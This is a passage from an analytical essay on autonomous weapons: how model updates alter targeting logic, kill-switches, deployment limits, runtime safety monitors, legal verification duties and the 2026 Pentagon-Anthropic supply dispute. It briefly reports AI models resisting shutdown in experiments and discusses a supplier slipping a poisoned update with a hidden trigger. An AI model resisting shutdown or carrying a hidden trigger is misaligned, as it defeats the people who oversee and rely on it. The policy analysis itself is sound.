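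The operator in the tractor case may have watched the old version of the munition for months without seeing it attack a farm vehicle. When the new version dives at a shape covered in branches, the operator may assume from experience that the target is a tank under netting. If the operator now needs 6 seconds instead of 3 to notice the mistake, stopping the attack takes 11 seconds in total, but the munition reaches its target in 10. If the supplier installs a new version every two weeks, the operator may never have time to learn how one version behaves before the next replaces it.

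Just telling operators about an update may not be enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites a finding that just notifying users of an update can help restore their trust after a failure, which is useful only if the new version deserves that trust. A better briefing would show operators the pictures on which the old and new models disagree, which might include one of a tractor covered in branches. Engineers who have compared the two versions already have those pictures.

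An update can also slow or block the kill-switch itself. Suppose the abort command runs on the same processor as the recognition model, and the new model is so large that the command takes 3 seconds to act instead of 1. The delay uses up the operator's 2 spare seconds, even though nobody changed the abort code. Or a programmer might protect the munition from interference by adding a rule that makes it ignore new commands during the last 100 metres of its dive, with no visible change to the operator's button.

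Engineers can reduce this danger by giving the stop switch its own receiver, processor and direct connection to the warhead's fuse, none of which a software update can alter. A speaker at the ICRC meeting suggested a similar approach for weapons that learn, using hardware limits that physically prevent certain actions. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, which is another reason to prevent the weapon's software from interfering with the switch. Testers should still try the switch after every update, because it shares an airframe and perhaps an antenna with the updated system. A separate switch also doesn't help an operator notice the mistake.

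### Military objections

Officers have good reasons to dislike kill-switches. An enemy who learned to imitate the abort command could make every drone break off its attack. If the drones shut down when they lose contact, the enemy could defeat all twenty with one powerful jammer.

The risk that an enemy will imitate the operator's commands is the easier one to reduce. The munition can ignore any command that lacks a code calculated from a secret key, and if each munition has its own key, capturing one doesn't give the enemy control of the rest. A false abort is also less dangerous than a false order to attack, because the enemy can use it to waste a munition but not to choose a target.

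Jamming is a harder problem, because armies want autonomous drones largely so that they can keep attacking when the radio fails. Requiring every drone to stop when it loses contact would give up much of that advantage. A compromise would let a drone finish attacking a target that a person had already confirmed, but not select a new one. This would preserve most of the benefit in Ukraine, where pilots often pick the targets. It would also prevent munitions from searching for their own targets while jammed, which is a real military disadvantage, but nobody could correct a munition's mistakes in those conditions.

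A weapon that halts may also fall into enemy hands, and its warhead could kill whoever finds it. Designers could have it fly home, disarm itself or self-destruct over empty ground. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a munition low on fuel can't return, and one without a reliable map can't identify empty ground. The cost of losing the weapon is a minor concern for a cheap loitering munition but matters more for a large drone the army expects to reuse.

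The objection is strongest for defensive weapons. If a gun stops while a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may die. Hawley accepts that people can't keep up with an attack by many missiles at once, and that operators who trust the system too little can also do harm. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from combat and that it was lucky no more missiles came. People can also overrule a machine when it is right. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

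These cases support using different designs for different weapons. It is usually acceptable for a munition that hunts vehicles to stop when there is doubt, because there may be another chance to attack a tank that escapes. A ship's gun needs a switch that its crew can use between attacks, when they have time to think. During an attack, they have to rely mostly on limits they set beforehand. The Geneva draft text has a clause on deactivation, but a weapon could have a working switch and still leave its operator too little time to use it.

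## Can limits on deployment make up for uncertainty about the logic?

An operator who has too little time to stop a munition in flight can still decide beforehand where it flies and for how long. Similarly, a commander who doesn't know how a munition tells tanks from tractors might still control what it can do by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of engagements.

Armed forces already rely on such limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons can't move, and a person supervises almost all of them. A ship's gun that fires at fast objects approaching over open sea can have much cruder decision logic than a munition searching a farming district.

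A clock can enforce a time limit and a counter can enforce a cap on engagements, whatever the decision logic. But a limit on the types of target works only if the recognition model identifies targets correctly. The limit to tanks didn't protect the tractor, because the new model classified it as a tank.

### How exposure multiplies mistakes

The expected number of wrongful attacks, *W*, is a product of four numbers:

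*W* = *d* × *A* × *T* × *q*

Here *d* is the number of civilian vehicles the munition encounters per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area, *T* is the time, and *q* is the share of those vehicles that it attacks. If *d* is 2, a mission over 10 square kilometres for 3 hours produces 60 encounters. If *q* is 1%, the commander should expect 0.6 wrongful attacks. If an update raises *q* to 5%, the expected number rises to 3.

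| Area | Time | Encounters | Wrongful attacks at 1% | Wrongful attacks at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 3 hours | 60 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10 km² | 36 minutes | 12 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A commander could offset the update by cutting the mission to 36 minutes. In the smallest mission, even the worse version makes only one wrongful attack in every 20 missions on average.

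When nobody knows the error rate, the formula can still give a worst case, in which the munition attacks every civilian vehicle it encounters and *q* is 1. On average, the smallest mission would then cause one wrongful attack and the largest would cause 60. This calculation requires no tests of the software, but few commanders would accept one wrongful attack per mission. To bring the worst case down to 0.05 wrongful attacks per mission, the commander would need a square kilometre that a civilian vehicle enters only once in ten hours. Limits can therefore replace knowledge of the logic only where there is almost no civilian traffic. Anywhere else, the commander needs at least a rough error rate to choose sensible limits. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* includes "context control" as part of human control, but holds that control rests first on knowledge of the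 weapon.

The estimate of *d* can be wrong too, because it includes passing traffic but not parked vehicles. If 20 cars are parked in a village inside the area, the munition may encounter all of them in its first few minutes, and a shorter mission will do little to protect them.

### A cap of one engagement

A cap on engagements limits the damage after the first mistake. In the largest mission, with the 5% error rate and no tanks in the area, the chance that at least one of the 60 civilian vehicles triggers an attack is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A cap of one therefore reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks from 3 to 0.95. At the 1% error rate, it reduces the number only from 0.6 to 0.45, because a second mistake was already unlikely.

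Now suppose the munition would also find three tanks on average during those three hours. Correct and mistaken attacks are then equally common, so its single strike is as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a tank.

A loitering munition that destroys itself when it attacks has a built-in cap of one attack. But a cap on each weapon doesn't limit the whole operation, since an army that launches 20 munitions can still make 20 mistakes. The cap has to cover all the weapons searching the same area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a legal precedent for such a cap. It bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller ones, but exempts weapons that, among other conditions, carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to find and attack a single object.

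### Orders, hardware and monitors

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to order people to respect it. The commander sets the area and the time, and an operator enters them. This costs nothing, but an operator who types 30 hours instead of 3 multiplies the exposure by ten.

Limits set by hardware are harder to get wrong than limits typed in as settings. A munition with a 30-minute battery can't search for 3 hours, even if someone enters that search time. But hardware limits are crude. At 30 metres a second, the munition can fly 54 kilometres in half an hour, so the battery won't keep it inside one square kilometre.

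A third method, called runtime assurance, is to add a small, fixed program that monitors the weapon and can override the learned part. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of a common version, the Simplex architecture: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that switches between them. In the munition, the learned software would search and steer while the monitor checked the position, the time and the number of attacks. If the munition was about to break a limit, the monitor would switch to the safe controller, which would disarm the warhead and fly the munition away.

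This suits a weapon whose software keeps changing. Engineers originally proposed Simplex partly so they could safely update the control software of running systems. The supplier could replace the recognition model every two weeks while the monitor stayed the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to constrain the learned controller's authority, not to verify the controller fully.

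*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the method worked on a modified F-16 jet. When the pilot deliberately flew towards a virtual boundary, the Guardrails software gradually took control after about 100 seconds and turned the jet to fly parallel to the boundary. It handed control back about 50 seconds later, when the pilot had turned away. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break a boundary, a minimum altitude and limits on the load from hard manoeuvres. The jet stayed inside the boundary every time, although the measured load slightly exceeded its limits. The software was overruling a pilot rather than a targeting program, so the flights are good evidence that it can enforce limits on area, but not that it can enforce limits on targets.

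A monitor has to act before the weapon reaches the boundary. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), which deals with ground vehicles, separates a layer that predicts a breach from one that brakes or steers to prevent it. A munition flying at 30 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees needs about 92 metres to turn. If the monitor takes a second to react and the position could be wrong by 20 metres, it has to start the turn about 140 metres from the line. That leaves only about half of a square kilometre for free flight. If an enemy feeds the munition a false position, the enforced boundary shifts away from the real one, so the monitor should also disarm the warhead when its position readings disagree.

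Monitors are much less help in recognising targets. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. For systems such as driverless cars, they propose letting the monitor use the learned software's output, which designers normally forbid, and they derive conditions under which this remains safe. A car's monitor can brake for any solid object ahead without identifying it, but a munition's monitor would have to distinguish targets from objects the munition should spare. To do that, it would need a recognition model of its own, which would make its own mistakes.

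### Who can widen a limit?

A limit is much weaker if the supplier's software updates can change it. A new release could reset the permitted area from 1 square kilometre to a factory default of 10, multiplying the exposure by ten without any change to the recognition model. Engineers can prevent this, as with the stop switch, by keeping the limits on a separate chip that updates can't reach. But a fault in the monitor is then slow to fix, because every munition has to go back to a depot.

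*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers weapons with built-in constraints, such as boundaries on a map, that would stop a state from using them to attack first. It recognises that the state could tamper with the weapons to remove the constraints, or build replacements without them. A separate chip makes tampering harder but doesn't stop the state from building replacements.

The manufacturer also can't fix every limit permanently, because the right area differs between missions. Somebody in the army must be able to set it, and that person can also set it too wide. Sari gives the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, as a real example of a weapon with a limit that users can change. In its standard use, a person assigns each bomb a target. The manufacturer says that if the bomb can't find that target, the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine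 whether it may attack another. An air force could therefore widen the bomb's role by rewriting those rules.

Commanders under wartime pressure to find more targets could loosen these limits, for example by enlarging a search area, much as officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold. If one officer doubles the area, another doubles the time limit and a third doubles the number of munitions, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises eightfold, though each officer may consider their own change modest. A sensible rule would let anyone tighten a limit, but only a commander outside the unit that wants more targets could loosen one. That commander should see the new total exposure before agreeing.

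### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that includes deployment limits and two bans. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) writes that it aims only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all autonomous weapons.

One proposed ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose workings and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. The ICRC lists weapons with machine learning among the likely examples, and is especially concerned about those whose functioning can change after activation. A broad reading of the ban could rule out most of the munitions that armies now want. On a narrower reading, a munition with a fixed, well-tested model could be allowed, because the ICRC asks users to predict its effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty". An untested update could then bring the same munition under the ban. On either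 reading, tight limits on area and time would not exempt a weapon whose user can't predict its effects.

The other ban would cover weapons that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed wording that covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier raising his hands to surrender may look much like one raising a rifle to a sensor. Even governments disagree about the meaning of a white flag, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call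 for this ban.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposes several restrictions that would apply together:

- They may attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- Their users must limit the duration, the area and the scale of use, including the number of engagements.
- Their users may deploy them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
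- A person must be able to supervise them and deactivate them in time, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise they must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves.

The Geneva draft also has clauses on scale and perimeter. The ICRC proposes no figures for area or time, understandably, because an area small enough to be safe in a desert would be reckless in a suburb. But without figures, a commander could call an operation covering 10 square kilometres for 3 hours "limited". The rule against using these weapons where civilians are present matters more, because it reduces *d* in the formula almost to zero.

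Landmines are the closest historical test of deployment limits. In 1996 states agreed to rules that included fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long some mines stayed active. Most states soon judged these rules insufficient for anti-personnel mines, and a 1997 treaty banned those mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. This history supports the ICRC's distinction between people and objects. It is weaker evidence against short missions, because a mine that stays active for ten years is dangerous for about 87,600 hours, compared with half an hour for the smallest mission in the table.

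### Do limits satisfy the duty to verify?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one the assessment covers. Sari calls the last task "individuation".

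The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars, shows how people and a machine can divide these tasks. Before launch, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set a certainty threshold. The Harpy then searches an area, compares the signals it detects with the library, and dives at a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. The signal it looks for is also what makes the radar a target. A weapon like the SPICE-250 instead uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so verification depends on how well those features distinguish tanks from everything else. Sari writes that if a weapon adjusted those features or its own certainty threshold, it would become harder to distinguish applying a legal classification from remaking it.

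Limits on area and time don't perform the fourth task. Suppose one tank passes through each square kilometre every ten hours, and the munition recognises all of them. With *d* at 2 and an error rate of 1%, about 83% of the vehicles it attacks are tanks. After the update raises the error rate to 5%, half are. These percentages are the same whether the munition searches 10 square kilometres for 3 hours or 1 square kilometre for 30 minutes, because a smaller mission reduces correct and mistaken attacks in the same proportion. Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". If the match is the only evidence about the target, a 50% chance doesn't meet Norway's standard, however small the area.

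Where the munition is used affects verification. If civilian traffic is a hundredth as heavy, about 99% of the vehicles the munition attacks are tanks, even with the worse model. A commander who sends it to a battlefield with almost no civilian traffic has therefore done part of the verification before launch. Shortening a mission over a farming district does not achieve this.

The ICRC relies on strict limits to make its assessment at activation possible. But Sari argues that because part of the duty remains after launch, reserving every legal assessment for people would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion. Sari would let a machine perform part of the duty if it can do so well enough, but would require people to take part when that is feasible and makes verification more reliable, other things being equal. In the largest mission after the update,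 the munition would find about six apparent targets in three hours. An operator with a working radio link could look at each one, so the duty would probably require the operator to do so.

Sari's argument seems stronger on this point, because limits on deployment don't confirm what the munition is about to hit. The argument also implies that an update can weaken verification even if every limit stays the same.

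### What limits cost, and when they fail

Hepworth and colleagues complain that human control defeats the purpose of autonomous systems. Their complaint also applies to deployment limits, and the figures partly support it. The largest mission encounters three tanks on average, and the smallest 0.05. An army would need 60 of the smallest missions to find as many tanks, and at the 5% error rate those missions would also make three wrongful attacks in total. If all the missions cover similar ground, making them smaller only spreads the same number of wrongful attacks over more launches.

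Limits on deployment reduce a weapon's usefulness less when people know roughly where the enemy is. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, in which weapons use AI for a limited task, such as refining their aim, instead of searching vast areas. A tight boundary makes such a weapon only slightly less useful, but it has a much greater effect on the Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours. If a radar crew learned that every Harpy stopped after 30 minutes, they could switch off the radar and wait. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would also make autonomous weapons less useful, because they could not attack soldiers in ordinary pickup trucks. An army could still attack those soldiers with other weapons, and the ICRC warns that fleeing civilians drive similar trucks.

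Civilians also move into areas that an army has cleared. Suppose a commander launches the munition over an evacuated district, and 40 families drive home during the last half-hour of the mission. At the 5% error rate, the munition can be expected to attack two of these families, unless a cap prevents the second attack. The ICRC warns that such changes can invalidate a commander's assessment and become more likely as a mission's area and duration increase. Short missions help because the commander can check the area again before each launch.

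Designers could also program the munition to break off its attack whenever it detects civilians nearby. Sari notes that this would be technically easier than judging proportionality, but would severely reduce the weapon's usefulness. Avoiding every civilian building or vehicle would be harder. The rule about nearby civilians would also not have saved the tractor driver if the software for detecting civilians had used the same faulty model.

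A low expected number of wrongful attacks doesn't make any of them lawful. Proportionality applies only to attacks on lawful targets, so it can't be used to justify an attack on a civilian tractor. The ICRC goes further and considers it an indiscriminate attack for a commander to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

No one could meet that standard if it covered every conceivable mistake, and Sari stresses that the duty to verify concerns the attacker's conduct, not the result. A commander who has done everything feasible doesn't necessarily break the law when a strike goes wrong. But suppose the commander knows that the update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, and the old version, which finds tanks just as well, is still available. Reinstalling it would reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks in the smallest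 mission from 0.05 to 0.01. A commander who launches the new version anyway hasn't done everything feasible, however small the area.

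## Who decides on changes when a company supplies the model?

A commander can reinstall the old version of a model only if the army still has a copy. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier decides how long the old version stays available. The supplier's power over a weapon's decision logic therefore depends largely on where the weights are stored and who holds a copy.

### Hosted, delivered and open models

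With a hosted model, the army sends a picture or a question to the supplier's servers and receives an answer. The supplier can replace the model's weights, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, add a filter that blocks some requests, or end the service. A contract can fix the version and require notice of changes, but the army can't inspect the servers to check that the supplier complies. Hosting suits decision support better than autonomous weapons, because a munition that loses its radio link can't reach the model.

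When a supplier delivers a model, it hands over the weights, and the military or a contractor runs them on a closed network. The supplier can no longer change that copy or see what people ask it. Engineers who have the weights can retrain them, and the supplier may never find out. The supplier keeps some influence because the model retains behavior from its original training, such as refusing certain requests. Retraining can weaken that behavior, but it may also have side effects on the model's other behavior.

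Anyone can download and alter an open model, and its maker can't withdraw the copies. Researchers linked to the Chinese military built ChatBIT on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, although Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time. Scale AI built Defense Llama on the same family of models with Meta's permission. An army that uses an open model doesn't need the maker's cooperation, but no supplier has to warn it about faults, and an enemy can study the same weights for weaknesses. The people who built the model may not know about its new use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that civilian AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat.

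| | Hosted | Delivered | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the version in use? | The supplier | Whoever holds the delivered copy | Whoever holds a copy |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes, at once | Only by relying on the contract | No |
| Can the supplier see how the army uses it? | Often | No | No |
| What enforces the maker's limits? | Filters, monitoring and the contract | The contract and trained habits | Licence terms and trained habits |

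### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the mostly undisputed history and quotes both sides' documents.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, which Anthropic delivered on platforms run by its partners. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not alter the model, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. To change it, Anthropic had to train a new model and replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, partly by giving it prompts that imitated real tasks and comparing its answers with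 people's.

Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract enforced those limits, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth instructed the department to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

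Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

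In his memorandum justifying the decision, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had by then told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In a later declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. If they did say that, his alarm is understandable, because a commander can't pause an operation while a company considers a request.

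The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who could rule out a fully autonomous weapon, and neither side's documents describe a plan to build one with Claude.

### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The statute behind that designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no evidence that a company arguing openly about contract terms would do so. The government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service, and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned"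 new version. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerns a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to cover anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

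*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority also worried about constrained models failing in the middle of an operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident discussed in Lin's order is weak support for this worry. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, a model's training can make it refuse a request even when its maker has no access to it.

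Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means deliberate subversion and deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

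The judges disagreed about Anthropic's treatment, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't change the copy the Pentagon is running, but it decides what the next version will be like. The maker therefore has more influence over an army that always wants the newest version than over one that keeps the old version.

### OpenAI's terms

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, accepting use for all lawful purposes. Under the contract wording it published, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, where it could keep running its own safety software. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed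 the agreed safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just won the business.

Anthropic had a firm prohibition but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI's prohibition is weaker because it follows Directive 3000.09, which allows approved autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, the prohibition would weaken further. But OpenAI kept more technical control, since it can monitor a hosted model and filter requests. The Pentagon ended up with a supplier that accepts its wording but has more power than Anthropic had to alter or withdraw the model.

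### Thirty days to deploy a new model

In his January memorandum, Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how thoroughly people check. Suppose a new language model will rank possible targets, and ten analysts each spend eight hours a day checking its recommendations against the underlying intelligence, for a total of 2,400 hours. At three minutes per recommendation, they could check 3,000 in about two days. At five hours each, the longest time that Israeli analysts reportedly needed, they could check only 480 in the whole month. If they found no mistakes in those 480, they could conclude from the 3/*n* rule that the model is wrong less than about once in 160 recommendations. If lawyers needed four weeks of the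 month for their own review, the analysts would have two days left, enough for 32 five-hour checks. Finding no mistakes in those would rule out only error rates above about 9%.

Suppliers could ease this by giving testers the model before its public release. The army could also use the new model for office work at first and keep the old one for targeting.

The memorandum doesn't remove the separate testing that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. The danger is greater for decision-support software, because the United States doesn't require a legal review of a targeting program that isn't part of a weapon. Such a program could receive a new model every few months after only a general evaluation.

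### Should a company be able to refuse a lawful use?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, whereas no one elected Anthropic. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks of such technology. If a company approved each operation, it would share in command without bearing any of the responsibility.

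The argument is weaker against a company that states its limits before it signs. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, so the Pentagon can decide what uses to allow without making every company sell on its terms. But if only one company could supply an essential model, the company could in practice determine what the armed forces were able to do by refusing, and the government would have a better case for compelling it or building its own model.

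An "any lawful use" clause also leaves the degree of human control to officials, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such and American limits on them are mostly internal policy. Those officials may not have tested the model well.

Anthropic's best argument is that makers know where their models fail. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is plausible, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that armed forces worry about lacking the expertise to keep their doctrine up to date. But a maker that knows how its language model fails may know little about a weapon that uses the model for one narrow task, such as translating intercepted radio messages. Anthropic also gave moral reasons, saying that dropping its limits would contradict its values. The technical objection might no longer apply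 as models improve, and the Pentagon could answer it with test results, but no test would answer the moral objection.

A maker's warning is valuable even if the government ignores it. Like the manual in Matthias's argument, it shifts responsibility to the user, because a commander who uses a model in a way its maker warned against can't easily plead ignorance when it fails. The Pentagon should want suppliers to disclose every weakness they know of, whether or not it lets them forbid a use. Punishing a supplier that publicly objects discourages such disclosure. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the risks. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.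 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### The supplier as a gap in state control

Michael's worry about a poisoned new version is technically sound, since ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. But it applies to every supplier whose training the army can't inspect. Lin noted that many companies selling software to the Pentagon could slip unwanted functions into an update. If Anthropic is excluded, its replacement could do the same. Even a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" could do it, because that term covers only how the army uses the model.

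Governments can also interfere with a supplier. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, the US government used its export-control powers in June 2026 to make Anthropic block access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An allied army that relied on a hosted American model for targeting could lose access to it in the same way, and neither the army nor the supplier would have any say in the decision.

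### Replaceable models and decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, take the dispute as their starting point and propose that states treat commercial models as replaceable parts. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task, and what happens if it fails
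- when to upgrade, keep or go back to a version
- when the system must refuse a request or refer it to someone senior
- the logs and other records
- final approval of any action, especially a lethal one

A supplier can weaken this control without meaning any harm. It can build restrictions into a model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or hide the reasons for its behaviour. Wei and Shu also warn that staff who work with one model for years may gradually adjust their expectations to what it will and won't do, until the army follows the supplier's policy out of habit.

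One design places state-controlled software between the model and any action. The model produces an output in a standard format. The state's software checks it against the state's rules, sends doubtful cases to a person, and records the version, the prompt and the outcome. No output can trigger an attack by itself. If a supplier withdraws its model, the software switches to another model or to a more limited mode.

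In the tractor case, the supplier could not have replaced the model unnoticed if the state had controlled versions. Someone in the army would have had to accept the new model, and the log would have recorded who did. An army could get much of this benefit just by insisting on delivery of the weights and the right to keep old versions.

That person wouldn't have learned about the tractors from the design. Replacing a model is a large change to the decision logic, so an army that can switch suppliers quickly also needs to test quickly. A standard format doesn't solve this, because the same score can mean different things when it comes from different models. If one model scores 100 objects at 0.91, 95 of them might be tanks. With another model, only 60 might be. The army would have to choose a new threshold each time it switched. Keeping a spare model ready also adds testing. If two suppliers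 each release a version every month, the army has 24 versions a year to test instead of 12.

Wei and Shu require a person to approve every consequential action, so their design suits only decision support and weapons that wait for approval. An autonomous weapon could use the version controls and logs, but not the final human check. The reported lowering of Lavender's threshold suggests that officials may also use their authority poorly, which the design does not prevent.

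A state may also hire a contractor to build its layer of software, as armies often do for such work. A contractor that wrote the rules for routing, refusal and logging could have more influence over targeting than the company that supplied the model. Wei and Shu's scheme has this weakness, because they keep its internal methods as a trade secret and have published no tests of it. A state that adopted it would need the right to inspect and change the code, or it would just depend on a different supplier.

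## What have states agreed, and could anyone check compliance?

A contract can stop a supplier from changing an army's targeting software without permission, but it doesn't restrict other armies' weapons. To restrict those, states need to agree on rules.

### China's evolution criterion

In 2022 China gave the Geneva expert group a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The paper listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it evolves. A weapon evolves, in China's sense, if it learns on its own from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

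The list makes most sense if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, since lethality alone would rule out every armed drone. But hardly any army would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of the target, so the ban would make armies give up very little that they want. A munition that learned on its own to attack new kinds of vehicle would be acceptable as long as its operator could switch it off.

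States could instead decide that evolution is enough to make a weapon unacceptable. That would restrict online learning but permit most other changes to decision logic. Officers could still lower thresholds, engineers could retrain a model every week and suppliers could replace it, because people make these changes and the weapon learns nothing in the field. The munition that hit the tractor would be allowed. So would a weapon that learned only what its makers expected, which would give makers a reason to predict a wide range of behaviour. A developer who had warned that a munition might learn to attack any vehicle could say afterwards that nothing the munition did was unexpected. It would be safer to compare what the weapon has learned with what its lawyers approved.

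### The December 2025 draft

The expert group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, organised the talks around a "rolling text" that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025 dealt with change in more detail than China's list. It was a draft, and its opening lines made every part provisional until states agreed on the whole. Most of its practical measures used "should", which is weaker than "must".

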